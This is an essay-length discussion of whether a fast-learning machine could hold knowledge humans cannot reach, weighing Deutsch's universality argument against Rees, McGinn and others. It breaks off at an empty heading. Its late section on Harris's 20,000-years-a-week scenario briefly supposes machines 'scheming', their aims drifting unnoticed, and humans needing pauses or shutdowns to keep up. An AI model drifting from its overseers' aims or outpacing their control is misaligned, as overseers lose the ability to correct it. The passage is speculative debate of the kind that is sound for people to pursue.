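# Could a fast-learning machine hold knowledge that humans cannot reach in practice? David Deutsch's universality argument and the cases that test it

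## The question, and what would count as knowledge beyond human reach

Philosophers use the term "cognitive closure" for the idea that some kinds of mind can never grasp certain truths. Learning machines raise the possibility of a more practical limit. A machine that kept learning far faster than people do might build up a body of knowledge that no person could catch up with, even if a person could understand any single piece of it.

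The worry is that learning speed alone could put whole domains of knowledge out of human reach. In one version, a machine does 20,000 years of thinking in a week, which leaves people no time to follow. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the quantum theory of computation, thinks people can understand whatever has an explanation, given enough time and capacity. His *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) argues that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, within limits of speed and memory that technology can equalize. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because Deutsch is talking about what people could understand, while the worry is mostly about what they will understand and when. Much also depends on what "knowledge" and "understand" mean, and Deutsch uses "knowledge" in an unusual way.

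### Knowledge without a knower

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, which requires a believer. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) instead defines it as information that tends to keep itself in existence once it has a physical form in a suitable environment. This definition does not require anyone to know the information, an idea that comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Deutsch's main example is DNA. An organism's genes cause its surroundings to turn raw materials into another such organism, which carries the same genes, so the genes persist despite constant mutation.

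Deutsch gave a more everyday example when the writer and podcaster Sam Harris interviewed him in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016). A scientist writes down several speculations on sheets of paper. The sheet with the one that turns out to be real knowledge isn't thrown away; journals publish the idea and other scientists study it. By this definition, books, genomes and minds hold knowledge, and a trained neural network can too.

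Persistence alone can't define knowledge, since a superstition may also last for thousands of years. In the same interview, Deutsch says that knowledge is true and useful as well. Molnar (2021), in a thesis that builds on Deutsch's writings, drops truth from the definition, along with justification and belief. "Useful" is probably a safer word than "true" for genes, which work without asserting anything. On either definition, it is fairly easy to agree that a machine has knowledge that people lack, but harder to say what sort of knowledge it is.

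### Explanations and rules of thumb

Deutsch's argument depends mostly on the distinction between knowledge that explains and knowledge that merely works. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) defines an explanation as a "statement about what is there, what it does, and how and why." His model example is the explanation of the seasons. The Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, so the northern hemisphere leans towards the sun for half of each year and the southern hemisphere for the other half. The hemisphere leaning towards the sun gets more heat per unit of area.

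The Greek myth of Persephone also explains winter. The goddess Demeter grieves whenever a marriage contract forces her daughter Persephone to return to the underworld, and she commands the world to grow cold. Deutsch counts this as a bad explanation because its details are easy to vary. A storyteller could replace the marriage contract with a war between gods and still get a winter every year. The axis-tilt account is hard to vary because it needs every detail to explain the seasons, so changing one would ruin the explanation.

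A good explanation also has what Deutsch calls reach, which means it solves problems beyond those it was created to solve. He imagines an ancient astronomer who has never travelled more than a few hundred kilometres from a Mediterranean island. This astronomer can work out from the tilt of the Earth's axis alone that seasons far to the south are opposite to those at home, and that a single day in the far north lasts six months.

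If the astronomer disliked these conclusions, he or she could amend the theory to say that the seasons come when the tilt implies in the known world, and on those same dates everywhere else. The amended version fits every observation available to the astronomer, but it no longer explains the seasons, even in the known world. Deutsch says it has become a rule of thumb, a "purely predictive theory." Rules of thumb, like the information in genes, are non-explanatory knowledge. They can have reach too, but their user can't tell how far it extends. Deutsch has a rule of thumb for cups-and-balls conjuring tricks that works on a certain class of tricks, and he points out that he could not know which class without an explanation of why the rule works.

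This matters for evolution as well as for conjurors. In an interview with the magazine Nautilus, Deutsch says that living things other than people can have knowledge only of things that affected whether some gene spread. No genome contains anything about quasars. He adds that "understand" is the wrong word for what evolution does.

In "The Theory of Everything", the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch compares an archive of recorded planetary positions with a formula that generates them. The formula covers infinitely more cases than the archive. But he argues that memorizing the formula gives no better understanding of the planets' motions than memorizing the archive, because neither explains why the planets move as they do. General relativity explains their motions in terms of curved space and time, and the predictions follow from that explanation.

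Understanding here means grasping an explanation well enough to restate it, use it on new questions and see where it would fail. Checking means only establishing that a result is correct, and people can often do that without understanding much. For example, anyone with a pencil can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97 and still have no idea how to find the factors of another number. In mathematics, software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, whether or not any person follows the argument.

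### What any computer can do, slowly

Deutsch bases his confidence about people on the universality of computation. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can imitate any other computer, and so can run any program the other can run.

*Linux/4004* describes an extreme case, in which the programmer Dmitry Grinberg ran Linux, a modern operating system, on the Intel 4004. The 4004, released in 1971, was the first commercial microprocessor, and Intel developed it for a calculator. It has 2,300 transistors and works on four bits at a time. It can add and subtract, but it has no instructions for the basic logical operations AND, OR and XOR. Grinberg wrote an emulator, a program that makes one processor imitate another. The 4004 fetches an instruction meant for a MIPS processor, a much later design, and produces the same result through a series of its own smaller steps. To add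 two 32-bit numbers, which the MIPS processor does in one instruction, the 4004 performs eight additions and carries from each to the next, much as a child adds long numbers column by column.

Linux runs on the Intel 4004, but it took 4.76 days to start, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux takes 4.76 days to boot on an ancient Intel 4004 CPU*, and 16 hours to list the files in a directory. The chip's own registers and stack hold only 112 bits, so Grinberg also had to attach modern memory to it.

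The imitating machine need not be made of silicon. GamesRadar's *Minecraft community stunned as mythical player vanishes for 3 years* describes a small language model that a player built out of blocks in the video game Minecraft. The model takes about two hours to reply with the game running at about 40,000 times its normal speed, so at normal speed a reply would take about nine years.

Deutsch regards universality as a law of physics rather than a theorem of mathematics. The principle in Deutsch's 2012 paper is that physics permits a computer capable of simulating any physical system, and a brain is a physical system. He told the investor Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that visiting aliens might have computers with more speed and more memory than ours, "but that's it." (He allows that this could be wrong if quantum theory is wrong.)

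The same paper's definition of universality leaves out limits on time and memory. If a computer needs *t* steps and *b* units of memory for a given input, a universal computer that imitates it may need up to *p*(*t*) steps and *q*(*b*) units, where *p* and *q* are polynomials. If *p*(*t*) were *t*², for instance, a million steps would become a trillion. Nobody knows of any polynomial bound for an ordinary computer that imitates a quantum one. Deutsch also points out that if the definition included limits on time and memory, there would be no universal computers, because no single design is the most efficient for every task.

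That seems to me-too-easily forgotten in arguments about people and machines.

The universality argument ignores limits on time and memory, and a slow learner is short of both. Deutsch replies that people can add more of each. But running a program is also different from understanding what it does. A patient clerk could carry out the 4004's steps with pencil and paper and learn nothing about Linux.

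### Closed for good, too long for one life, or too late

"Humans cannot access it" could mean that no human could ever understand the knowledge, even with unlimited time and any aid, including brain implants. This is called cognitive closure, and Deutsch denies that it applies to humans.

Knowledge could also be out of reach in practice because learning it would take longer than a lifetime. As a rough guide, the 4004 takes nearly 7,000 times as long to start up as a computer that boots in one minute. A person at the same disadvantage would need nearly 7,000 years to retrace one year of a machine's work. People could in principle understand any part of that work, but no one would live long enough to get through all of it.

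Or people might understand a machine's reasoning too late to use it. A team might master the reasoning in five years, for example, when the decision that depends on it is due next week.

Deutsch's claim gives little assurance that people can understand something within a lifetime or by a deadline, and he doesn't say that it does. When he says that a theory predicts something "in principle", he means that the prediction follows logically, even if the computation is too large to be physically possible. Harris pressed him on a related point with a story about two surgeons on an island whose friend has appendicitis. They know everything about removing an appendix, but everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese. Deutsch agreed that there might be no knowledge that could save the friend on the island. He added that nobody can reach the nearest star within a year, either. Both examples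 are about limits on what people can do, but a deadline limits what they can understand in much the same way.

Concrete cases therefore can't settle whether any knowledge is permanently beyond human reach. If people fail to understand a result for ten years, they may succeed in the eleventh. Cases are much better evidence about whether people can understand something within a lifetime or by a deadline.

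### One person or all of humanity

"Humans" is also ambiguous, because it can mean one person or all people together. As a child, Deutsch heard that a learned person in ancient times could know everything that was known, and that this had since become impossible. He refused to believe that it was now impossible. By "known" he meant understood, not memorized, and one good theory can cover infinitely many facts. Many astrophysicists understand planetary motion as fully as anyone does, though none of them could memorize the data.

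That hope depends on short explanations being available. Where they aren't, people divide the work. Harris observes that life is too short to check everyone's work, so people rely on experts. Deutsch accepts this because he thinks the experts' process of correcting errors approximates what he would do himself if he had the time and background. But a thousand specialists may each understand one part of a result, and together be able to check and use it, while nobody understands how the parts fit together. In this report, knowledge is reachable in practice only if some person could understand it with the time, memory and tools that people actually have.

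### Five questions to ask of a case

Anyone who thinks that a machine has knowledge beyond human reach should be able to answer these:

1. What does the machine hold: an explanation, non-explanatory knowledge, or a bare answer?
2. Can people state it, in a form that someone could read?
3. Can people check it, either themselves or with software that they have reason to trust?
4. Can people understand it, well enough to use it on new questions and see where it would fail?
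5. What do the stating, checking and understanding cost, and how long after the machine do people get there?

Deutsch imagines that extraterrestrials give humanity an oracle that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. People can state each prediction and check it by doing the experiment, but they gain no understanding from it. If the oracle predicts that a new spaceship will explode on takeoff, engineers still have to work out why and how to prevent it. Part of the difficulty is describing each experiment precisely enough to get a useful answer, which Deutsch thinks would often be more trouble than doing the experiment. The oracle is not a counterexample to his view, because it contains no explanation that people could fail to grasp. A machine that had an explanation but could not convey it to people in time would be a more serious test.

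## Rees's chimpanzee and Deutsch's argument from universality

Some of what a fast-learning machine learned might be beyond people altogether, even if they could otherwise keep up with it. Martin Rees, a British cosmologist and then Astronomer Royal, thinks nature may contain such things. In an interview for Prospect's *Cosmic man* (2010), he said that human brains evolved for life on the African savannah, and that there is no particular reason they should be suited to understanding reality at its deepest level. He found it remarkable that people had reached quantum theory and Einstein's theory of gravity. A chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, and other parts of reality might be beyond people in the same way.

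Rees's comparison is unsettling because a chimpanzee doesn't know what it is missing. In a later essay for Prospect, Rees suggests that people may be as unaware of some crucial phenomena as a monkey is of the nature of stars. Rees (2010) also wrote in *In the beginning* that physicists might never understand the basic nature of space and time because the mathematics is too hard, but he expected people to reach their limits sooner with very complex systems, above all their own brains.

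The philosopher Colin McGinn had already defined the idea in 1989. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, and that people can never form a concept of that property, much as a dog can never form a concept of an electron. Philosophers call this view mysterianism.

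Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, spell out what cognitive closure requires. The obstacle to knowledge has to lie in the mind, not in the world. People can't see past the edge of the visible universe, but no other creature in our position could either, so that isn't cognitive closure. The obstacle also has to exist in principle, not just in practice through a lack of time, interest or money, and it has to shut people out of the true theory completely. Knowledge that would take a person 7,000 years to learn is therefore not closed to people in McGinn's sense.

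### Deutsch's reply in five premises

Deutsch answers Rees by name in chapter 3 of *The Beginning of Infinity*. He asks what Rees means by the "capacity" of our brains. If Rees means speed and memory, people can get help from computers, just as they have had help from pencil and paper for centuries. If Rees means that some other intelligence could understand things that people couldn't, even with any amount of such help, Deutsch thinks this is "just another claim that the world is not explicable."

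Deutsch doesn't set the argument out as a list, but with what he adds in chapters 6 and 7 it has roughly five premises:

1. The world is explicable. To say that only superhuman beings could explain some part of it amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.
2. Explanations are information, and creating or following an explanation is a form of computation.
3. Brains and general-purpose computers have the same repertoire. Apart from speed and memory, whatever program one of them can run, the others can run too.
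4. People can add speed and memory.
5. People can create explanations of any kind, so nothing about how human minds work puts some explanations permanently out of reach.

If all five premises are true, people can understand anything that any being can understand. Premises 3 and 4 concern hardware, and premise 5 concerns software. Deutsch makes the same division in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel asked why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, Deutsch answered that half of the reason was about hardware and the other half about software.

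He also told Patel what he thinks of the ape. It could run a fully human mind. Someone would have to make intricate changes to its neurons in order to transfer the program, but they wouldn't have to repair or enlarge anything. An ape's brain has much less memory than a human brain and lacks some of its specialized modules, but Deutsch guesses that this wouldn't matter much, because people never use everything they have at once. His own ability to play the piano, for instance, was doing nothing for him during the interview. (He thinks the experiment would be highly immoral, since it would deliberately create a person in a deficient brain.)

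Deutsch takes a similar view of early humans. He says they were "barely people" for most of the history of the species, though not because their brains were inadequate.

Rees pictures a scale of difficulty, with quantum theory somewhat beyond the chimpanzee's reach and something else somewhat beyond ours. For Deutsch, the chimpanzee can't create explanations of any difficulty, because it lacks the program that creates them.

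But if an ape's brain is good enough to run a human mind, then good enough hardware achieves very little by itself, since apes have had it for millions of years and have never explained anything. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 5, which is about software, although the talk of universal computers can make it sound as if the hardware were enough to establish the conclusion.

### Would a limit on people be supernatural?

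Deutsch supports premise 1 by referring back to the myth of Persephone. He says that people who are willing to believe in a realm only superhumans could explain need not have given up the Greek gods. He made the same point to Naval (2023) in *David Deutsch*, saying that to assume a more powerful way of creating knowledge than the human way is to invoke the supernatural, which is always a bad explanation.

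However, McGinn claims only that humans could never explain certain things, not that nobody could. *Mysterianism Revisited* (McGinn, 2014) lists among its tenets that a thing can be unknowable and still exist, and that there is no such thing as unintelligible reality "tout court". Things are intelligible or unintelligible to a particular kind of mind. Electrons are a mystery to dogs, but nobody thinks this makes electrons supernatural.

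The science journalist John Horgan goes further in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*. He thinks Rees's view is the more scientific of the two because, according to science, natural selection shaped people to reproduce and not to understand black holes.

Deutsch gave a better defence when Patel asked what could falsify his view. He said that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. He objects that each claim of a limit is a bad explanation, because the same kind of claim could be made about anything. Someone could just as well claim that a humanoid robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and would recite prepared remarks for the next few minutes. Deutsch said that a claim that something is impossible makes sense only with an explanation of why it is impossible.

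Mathematics has limits of this kind. Logicians have proved that some propositions are undecidable, meaning that no proof from the accepted axioms can settle them either way. Deutsch thinks that even these limits wouldn't stop people from understanding nature. If a law of physics contained a function *f*(*x*) whose values nobody could compute, physicists would write *f*(*x*) into the law and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions, but they could still understand the law.

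This seems a good reason not to believe in any particular barrier until someone explains it, but it doesn't show that there are no barriers. Rees says only that there could be aspects of reality beyond our brains, and that could be true without anything supernatural. Horgan's appeal to evolution does little to show that barriers exist, though, because natural selection didn't shape people to play the piano either, yet they can. So premise 1 works better as a rule about who has the burden of proof than as a fact about the universe.

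### Is a brain a general-purpose computer?

Universality in Deutsch's sense tends to arrive suddenly. Colossus, the British wartime codebreaking machine, had the technology to be a universal computer, but it wasn't quite set up as one and was only ever used to break codes. The American ENIAC, designed in the same period to calculate artillery tables, was later used to forecast the weather and to work on the hydrogen bomb. A review of Deutsch's book on the website Fourmilab makes the same point about writing. A phonetic alphabet can spell any word its sounds can form, including words not yet invented, whereas a system of pictures needs a new picture for each new word.

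The claim that brains belong in the same class as ENIAC is only partly supported by proof. Deutsch told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that he had proved that if quantum theory is true, Turing's conjecture about universal computers holds in physics. This condition matters because he also told Patel that we know quantum theory is false. He presumably means that a better theory will replace it, as relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity. The better theory may well permit universal computers too, but nobody can prove that in advance.

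Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) raises another doubt. The blogger, who admits to not following all the details, thinks Deutsch's proof concerned quantum computers and a broader notion of computation than Turing's. The blogger therefore finds it odd that Deutsch credits the idea to Turing and to Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the nineteenth century.

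Deutsch's proof is about a computer that imitates a physical system, such as a brain. Premise 3 also needs the reverse, a brain that can run any program a computer can. This is fairly easy to show. Turing modelled his original machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and a patient person with enough paper can follow any program one step at a time. But following a program's steps is a strange way to have it in your brain, which will be a problem for premise 2.

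A brain might still contain special tissue that no amount of ordinary computing could replace. Perhaps people can love, or have mathematical insight, only because of such tissue, and extraterrestrials have other kinds that people lack. Deutsch answers Patel that this tissue is connected to the rest of the brain in the usual way, receiving signals from neurons and sending out signals and chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could replace it, and a person born without the ability to love could then love. This seems right if a piece of brain matters only for its effects on the other pieces, an assumption most neuroscientists would probably accept.

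A more awkward objection is that nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, whereas computers are universal partly because their owners can erase one program and install another. People may carry permanent assumptions, such as the innate grammar Noam Chomsky proposed or the categories of space, time and cause through which Immanuel Kant thought people must perceive everything. Deutsch accepts that some of our software may be genetic, but he told Patel that this only means it is there at the beginning, not that it cannot be changed.

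Physics gives Deutsch some support. People are probably born expecting space to be flat, yet they have learned to reason about curved space. That doesn't show whether they can work around every inborn assumption, and we can't settle that question from the brain's hardware.

### Adding memory

A true universal computer has unlimited memory, which no brain or other physical system has. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), an online critique of Deutsch, argues that he confuses universality in theory with what a thinker can do in practice. All general-purpose computers can in theory perform the same computations, but a small, slow one is much less capable than a large, fast one.

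One can go further and say that a limit on quantity amounts to a limit on kind. Suppose nobody could follow a certain explanation without keeping a million interlocking parts in mind at once. A person who can manage only nine hundred thousand would understand less than nine tenths of it, and perhaps none of it.

Deutsch would agree that the person needs more memory, but he argues that they can get it. Understanding a finite explanation takes only a finite amount of memory, and people can build more when they need it. He told Patel that if somebody makes a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel objected that human memory and speed aren't so easy to expand, but put the point off until later. How soon anyone could expand them is a separate and important question.

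Patel suggested that we may only ever be able to reach a finite amount of matter in an expanding universe, which would limit the total amount of computation. Deutsch guesses that there is no such limit, and says that if there were, it would come from the universe and not from human hardware. It would also apply to any machine. This is a fair reply when comparing people with machines, but under such a limit "any explanation" could only mean any explanation that fits in the part of the universe we can reach.

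Rees suspects that complex systems such as brains or machines can never know everything about themselves. Deutsch similarly accepts that a computer inside the universe could never simulate the whole universe, partly because it would have to simulate itself. But people don't normally explain things by simulating every part of them. Biologists can explain why a heart has valves without tracking its atoms. A person could lack the memory to simulate a brain and still understand how brains work, as long as a short enough explanation exists.

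### Carrying out a computation without understanding it

Rees accepts part of Deutsch's argument, saying in his later essay for Prospect that any process is in principle computable. But he doesn't think that computing something is the same as having insight into it, and he still suspects that some truths are too complex for "unaided" human brains to grasp fully.

The Ackermann function shows the difference nicely. It takes two whole numbers and returns a third, by these rules:

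- *A*(0, *n*) = *n* + 1
- *A*(*m*, 0) = *A*(*m* − 1, 1)
- *A*(*m*, *n*) = *A*(*m* − 1, *A*(*m*, *n* − 1)) in all other cases

A child could apply the rules that define the Ackermann function, *A*. *A*(3, 3) is 61 and *A*(4, 1) is 65,533. *A*(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and all the matter in the visible universe would not be enough to write out *A*(5, 5). Given unlimited time and paper, a clerk could compute *A*(5, 5) without understanding any better what it meant. A mathematician doesn't need to compute *A*(5, 5) to understand why the calculation always ends: each new step either lowers the first number, or keeps it the same and lowers the second.

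The philosopher John Searle made the point about language with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes and copies out the ones the rules prescribe. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, in a person or a machine. If he is right, premise 2 is false.

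Deutsch can't accept that conclusion, since he thinks that a mind is a program and a brain is the computer it runs on. He can accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, though the man and the rulebook together might. Universality implies that understanding is itself a program, which runs in the brain of anyone who understands, and that a human brain could run that program too. It doesn't imply that a person understands every program whose steps they follow. Deutsch told Patel that Brett Hall, a writer and podcaster who popularizes Deutsch's ideas, would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to go through the process of learning. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents it. If he did learn Mandarin, he would understand it in the ordinary way, without looking up shapes in a rulebook.

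This saves premise 2, but it also shows that being able to run any program, however slowly, does little to show that a person could understand any explanation. The Intel 4004 can run Linux because Grinberg wrote an emulator for it. If a person emulated an alien mind with pencil and paper, the emulated alien would understand alien science, very slowly, but the person would not understand it just by carrying out the steps. The explanation would have to become part of the person's own thinking.

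Deutsch quotes a remark about tools that he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The important results of Einstein's pencil work went back into his head, where he could reason with them further. But very little of a billion-page notebook would ever get back into anyone's head. The person and the notebook together might hold the explanation while the person held almost none of it.

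Deutsch's followers can reply that the boundary is arbitrary. If extra memory were connected to the brain so smoothly that its owner thought with it, calling it an external tool would be odd. That is a reasonable reply, and it means that a suitably enlarged person could understand what the notebook held. But a five-year-old with the right toy might learn every symbol-moving step behind the logic of computer chips without knowing what any of it was for. The child couldn't work out a forgotten rule again, and might not notice that it was gone. Twenty years later the same person may be a chip designer and still be unable to explain the job to a five-year-old. An enlarged future person might be just as unable to explain the notebook to us. In that case people could reach the explanation in principle, but nobody alive now could.

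### From computing anything to explaining anything

Even if brains can run every program, it doesn't follow that human minds can arrive at every explanation, so Premise 5 needs its own support. The ape that Deutsch described to Patel is a counterexample to that inference, since by his own account it has suitable hardware but explains nothing.

Deutsch starts from how people come up with ideas. When Naval asked him about universality, he agreed that it is what lets people connect any idea to any other, and said that "universal" means that we can get to any idea and criticize it. Evolution can't do this, because it has to move in small steps, each of which leaves a living organism. In the earlier interview, he gave Naval the example of the bombardier beetle, which squirts boiling water at its enemies. That ability could evolve gradually because cold water is some use and warm water is a little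 more use. A campfire has no partly working version, so evolution couldn't reach it in the same way. Many animals would have benefited from a campfire, but only humans and their close extinct relatives have ever made one.

An engineer can leap across gaps of this sort. He or she can consider making wings out of paper and reject the idea within hours, without crashing an aircraft.

This is a good argument that human thought reaches further than evolution does. It doesn't show that human thought can reach everything, because thought could get past the obstacles that stop evolution and still have limits of its own.

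Premise 5 is a conjecture, and in chapter 7 of his book Deutsch is open about how much he is guessing. He guesses that any genuine artificial intelligence would be a person, a "general-purpose explainer" like us. He says there could conceivably be other levels of universality in between, but he "tentatively" assumes there aren't, because he knows of no plausible argument for them and humans seem to have acquired all the relevant attributes in one jump. He has told Naval that nothing can be proved about artificial general intelligence until someone has a theory of it. The same must apply to people, since nobody has a theory of how people create explanations either.

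The history of science is impressive but biased evidence for universality. People have explained the seasons, heredity and the insides of stars, none of which helped anyone survive on the savannah. But if there were an explanation that humans couldn't think of, it wouldn't appear in the record as a failure. At most there would be a stubborn problem on which people made no progress. McGinn thinks consciousness is such a problem, while Deutsch thinks people just haven't solved it yet.

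If a machine had such an explanation, people could at least try to learn it and see where they got stuck.

### Vlerick and Boudry's case against closure

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry also reject cognitive closure, but they don't rely on universal computation. In a 2017 paper, they argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure, which they call representational closure and psychological closure. People face representational closure if they can't produce the true theory of something, and psychological closure if they have the true theory but can't grasp it intuitively.

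A theory's truth does not depend on whether people can imagine what it describes. Anyone can grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun and planets circle the Earth, but it is false. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition of two places at once. Physicists use the theory with great success, though perhaps none of them can imagine what it describes.

McGinn needs to show that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach. According to Vlerick and Boudry, all his evidence is about how baffling the problem feels, such as his remark that "the head spins in theoretical disarray." Quantum theory also baffled physicists, but they found it anyway. In a footnote, Vlerick and Boudry say they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that human minds are open to everything, or even to consciousness.

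McGinn does have a more specific argument. He conjectures that people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding laws for how the elements combine, and that conscious states can't be built out of brain parts in this way. This is the kind of reason Deutsch asks for when someone claims that something is impossible. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that the conjecture is speculative and has little to do with current cognitive science. They also point out that to be sure of his conclusion, McGinn would need to know the nature of consciousness, the makeup of the human mind, and why the two don't fit, even though he holds that humans can't understand consciousness.

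They add that McGinn and his allies tend to consider the brain alone, whereas scientists work with mathematics, instruments, computers and each other. Extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago might have reported that humans had evolved among medium-sized, slow objects in weak gravity and would never understand curved space-time unless their biology changed. Human biology has hardly changed since, and the report would have been wrong. They argue that anyone who calls a mystery permanent should therefore have to show that no possible combination of such aids would help.

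That is a lot to ask, and perhaps unfair, since nobody can survey every possible aid. Deutsch puts the burden of proof in the same place.

But Vlerick and Boudry require less for access to the truth than Deutsch would. For them, it is enough that physicists can use an equation to describe particles accurately, whether or not anyone grasps it. Deutsch would want to know what the equation implies about reality. He thinks quantum theory makes perfect sense once one accepts that there are many universes, in which a particle takes every path open to it. In Scientific American, Horgan objects that very few other physicists find this compelling, and wonders whether something is an explanation if almost nobody else thinks so.

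But people can understand something without being able to picture it. No one can visualize a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but mathematicians can say how many corners it has (16) and why. Boudry and colleagues describe something similar in physicists. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results. An expert often knows roughly what answer to expect before calculating, and can sense that a conclusion is wrong without always being able to say how. These abilities are a good part of what someone needs to apply an explanation to new questions and see where it would fail.

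Their account of the possible limits of human understanding is also more useful for practical purposes than McGinn's. They expect a swamp rather than a wall, with each advance taking more effort than the last but no point at which progress becomes impossible. They concede that some day only a few people, and eventually nobody, may be able to grasp some theories.

They are reassured by what groups can understand, and say that the scientific community understands the discovery of the Higgs boson even though probably no single scientist understands all of it. That is less reassuring if the question is whether any one person could understand what a machine knows.

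### Patel's challenge from differences between people

Patel asked Deutsch why people differ so much if they are all universal explainers. He cited figures from the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which between 21 and 24 percent of Americans fall into the lowest level. He described people at that level as unable to find the expiry date on a driver's licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing or invent one of its algorithms. If they couldn't, he said, the theory of universal explainers seems to fail.

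Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage so severe that their hardware would need repair. A quarter of the population can't be in that position, so he thinks their difficulty is "definitely software". He argued that they could learn to read the licence, and eventually learn about quantum computers, if their circumstances led them to want it enough. He gave the example of members of his family who had to migrate to a very alien place a couple of generations ago and quickly learned languages they had never expected or wanted to speak.

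Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly the same as one person's scores on two different days. Skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Shared genes and brains easily explain this, but it is hard to see how shared choices would.

Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere and that twin studies can't control for everything. Purely as an illustration, he suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might respond, without noticing, to some aspect of appearance that identical twins share. Patel pointed out that this requires a trait that no researcher has identified but that parents in different families respond to reliably.

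On the evidence in that exchange, Patel has the stronger case. "Definitely" is too strong a word for something Deutsch supports with a hypothetical. But Deutsch's argument against Rees doesn't depend on this point. It requires people to have the same range, which they could have even if some learn much faster than others for genetic reasons. Some of Deutsch's admirers claim more. According to the podcast episode *Universality and IQ*, Brett Hall argues that universality makes everyone equally intelligent, in the sense of having an equal capacity to learn. The five premises don't support that, because they leave out speed and memory.

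Deutsch also told Patel that quantum computing would be hard for some people with perfectly good brains because of how much they would have to learn first. Someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear, as Deutsch supposes prehistoric people did, would have to learn much of our civilization, while someone whose culture has our mathematics, physics and logic but another language would only have to learn the language.

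He means this as good news, since people can learn a civilization's knowledge. But a machine that had been learning very fast for a long time might have built up something like a civilization's worth of knowledge, which people would have to learn before the machine's explanations made sense to them. The difference between people and the machine would be entirely in software, but learning enough to understand it could still take longer than a lifetime.

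### What the argument concludes

If the premises hold, a human could understand any explanation that any being could have, given enough time, memory and learning. The amount needed can differ for each explanation, and the premises put no limit on it, so a fixed amount, such as a lifetime with a good computer, may not be enough for all of them. Premise 5 is still a conjecture, so the conclusion is one too.

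Deutsch doesn't promise that people will gain the knowledge they are capable of gaining. He told Naval that people can beat viruses, but that this doesn't mean they will. He also sometimes states the claim more narrowly. In Scientific American's *Is science infinite?*, Horgan reports Deutsch telling him that he thinks "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery." That allows for permanent mysteries that aren't worth understanding, and it sets no limit on how long the others will last.

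Deutsch leaves out time and memory on purpose, as he does in his formal definition of universality. He told Patel that our brains can run any program, then immediately added that he didn't really mean "any", because no brain could solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe. He also said that although he and Patel could in a sense have any conversation, they would probably both be dead in a hundred years, so they could actually have only a strictly limited number of conversations.

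## Harris's machine that thinks for 20,000 years in a week

Deutsch's argument allows people as much time as they need. Harris pressed him on this in December 2015, in the same podcast as the story of the two surgeons. Deutsch had just compared artificial minds to wayward teenagers, who have their own ideas and have always faced adults trying to hold them back. Harris asked him to imagine teenagers who are no more intelligent than we are but think a million times faster. Each week that people let them scheme, they would do 20,000 years' worth of human thinking.

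Deutsch replied that a gap of 20,000 years has to start as a smaller one. The machines will have done one year of thinking before they have done 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000, and at that point, he said, "they would like to take us along with them." While they are only five years ahead, people can adopt whichever of their ideas are better than ours and argue with them about the rest.

Harris objected that all this could happen in minutes or hours. Deutsch answered that technology that can do it in years will come before technology that can do it in minutes. He said the slower technology will be "brain add-on technology", which people can use too. Harris then asked what would happen if the machine were easier to build than the add-ons.

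The two men were mostly arguing about safety, and whether the machines' aims would drift away from ours before anyone noticed. But the same timetable applies to what the machines know. Harris rounded up slightly, since a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years. At that speed, the stages Deutsch describes go by like this:

| Years of thinking done | Time on our clocks |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 32 seconds |
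| 5 | 2 minutes 38 seconds |
| 80 | 42 minutes |
| 5,000 | 1.8 days |
| 10,000 | 3.7 days |
| 19,000 | 1 week |

So the machine is one year ahead about half a minute after it starts. A person who takes five seconds to ask it a question gives it 58 days to think. If someone spent a year learning what it had worked out in its first year, the machine would have done another million years of thinking by the time they finished.

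### What Deutsch's reply needs

People can keep up only if the machine pauses, its speed increases slowly, or they get faster in time.

The machine could pause to let people catch up, since a program can stop for a year without getting bored, or its owners could switch it off. Deutsch expects the machines to want to take people along because they would start out as members of our culture. But one pause wouldn't be enough. If people needed a year to learn each year of the machine's thinking, it would have to stop for a year after every 32 seconds of running. Its week of work would then take 19,000 years, and its speed would benefit nobody very much. Competing owners might not accept that.

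A gradual speed-up is probably more realistic, since machines that think twice or ten times as fast as people are likely to come before machines that think a million times as fast. But this would only give people warning, because a machine that thinks ten times as fast as a person still gains nine years of thinking on that person every year. People would have to use the warning to prepare, for example by developing a way to enforce pauses or the add-ons that Deutsch has in mind.

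### Faster but no cleverer

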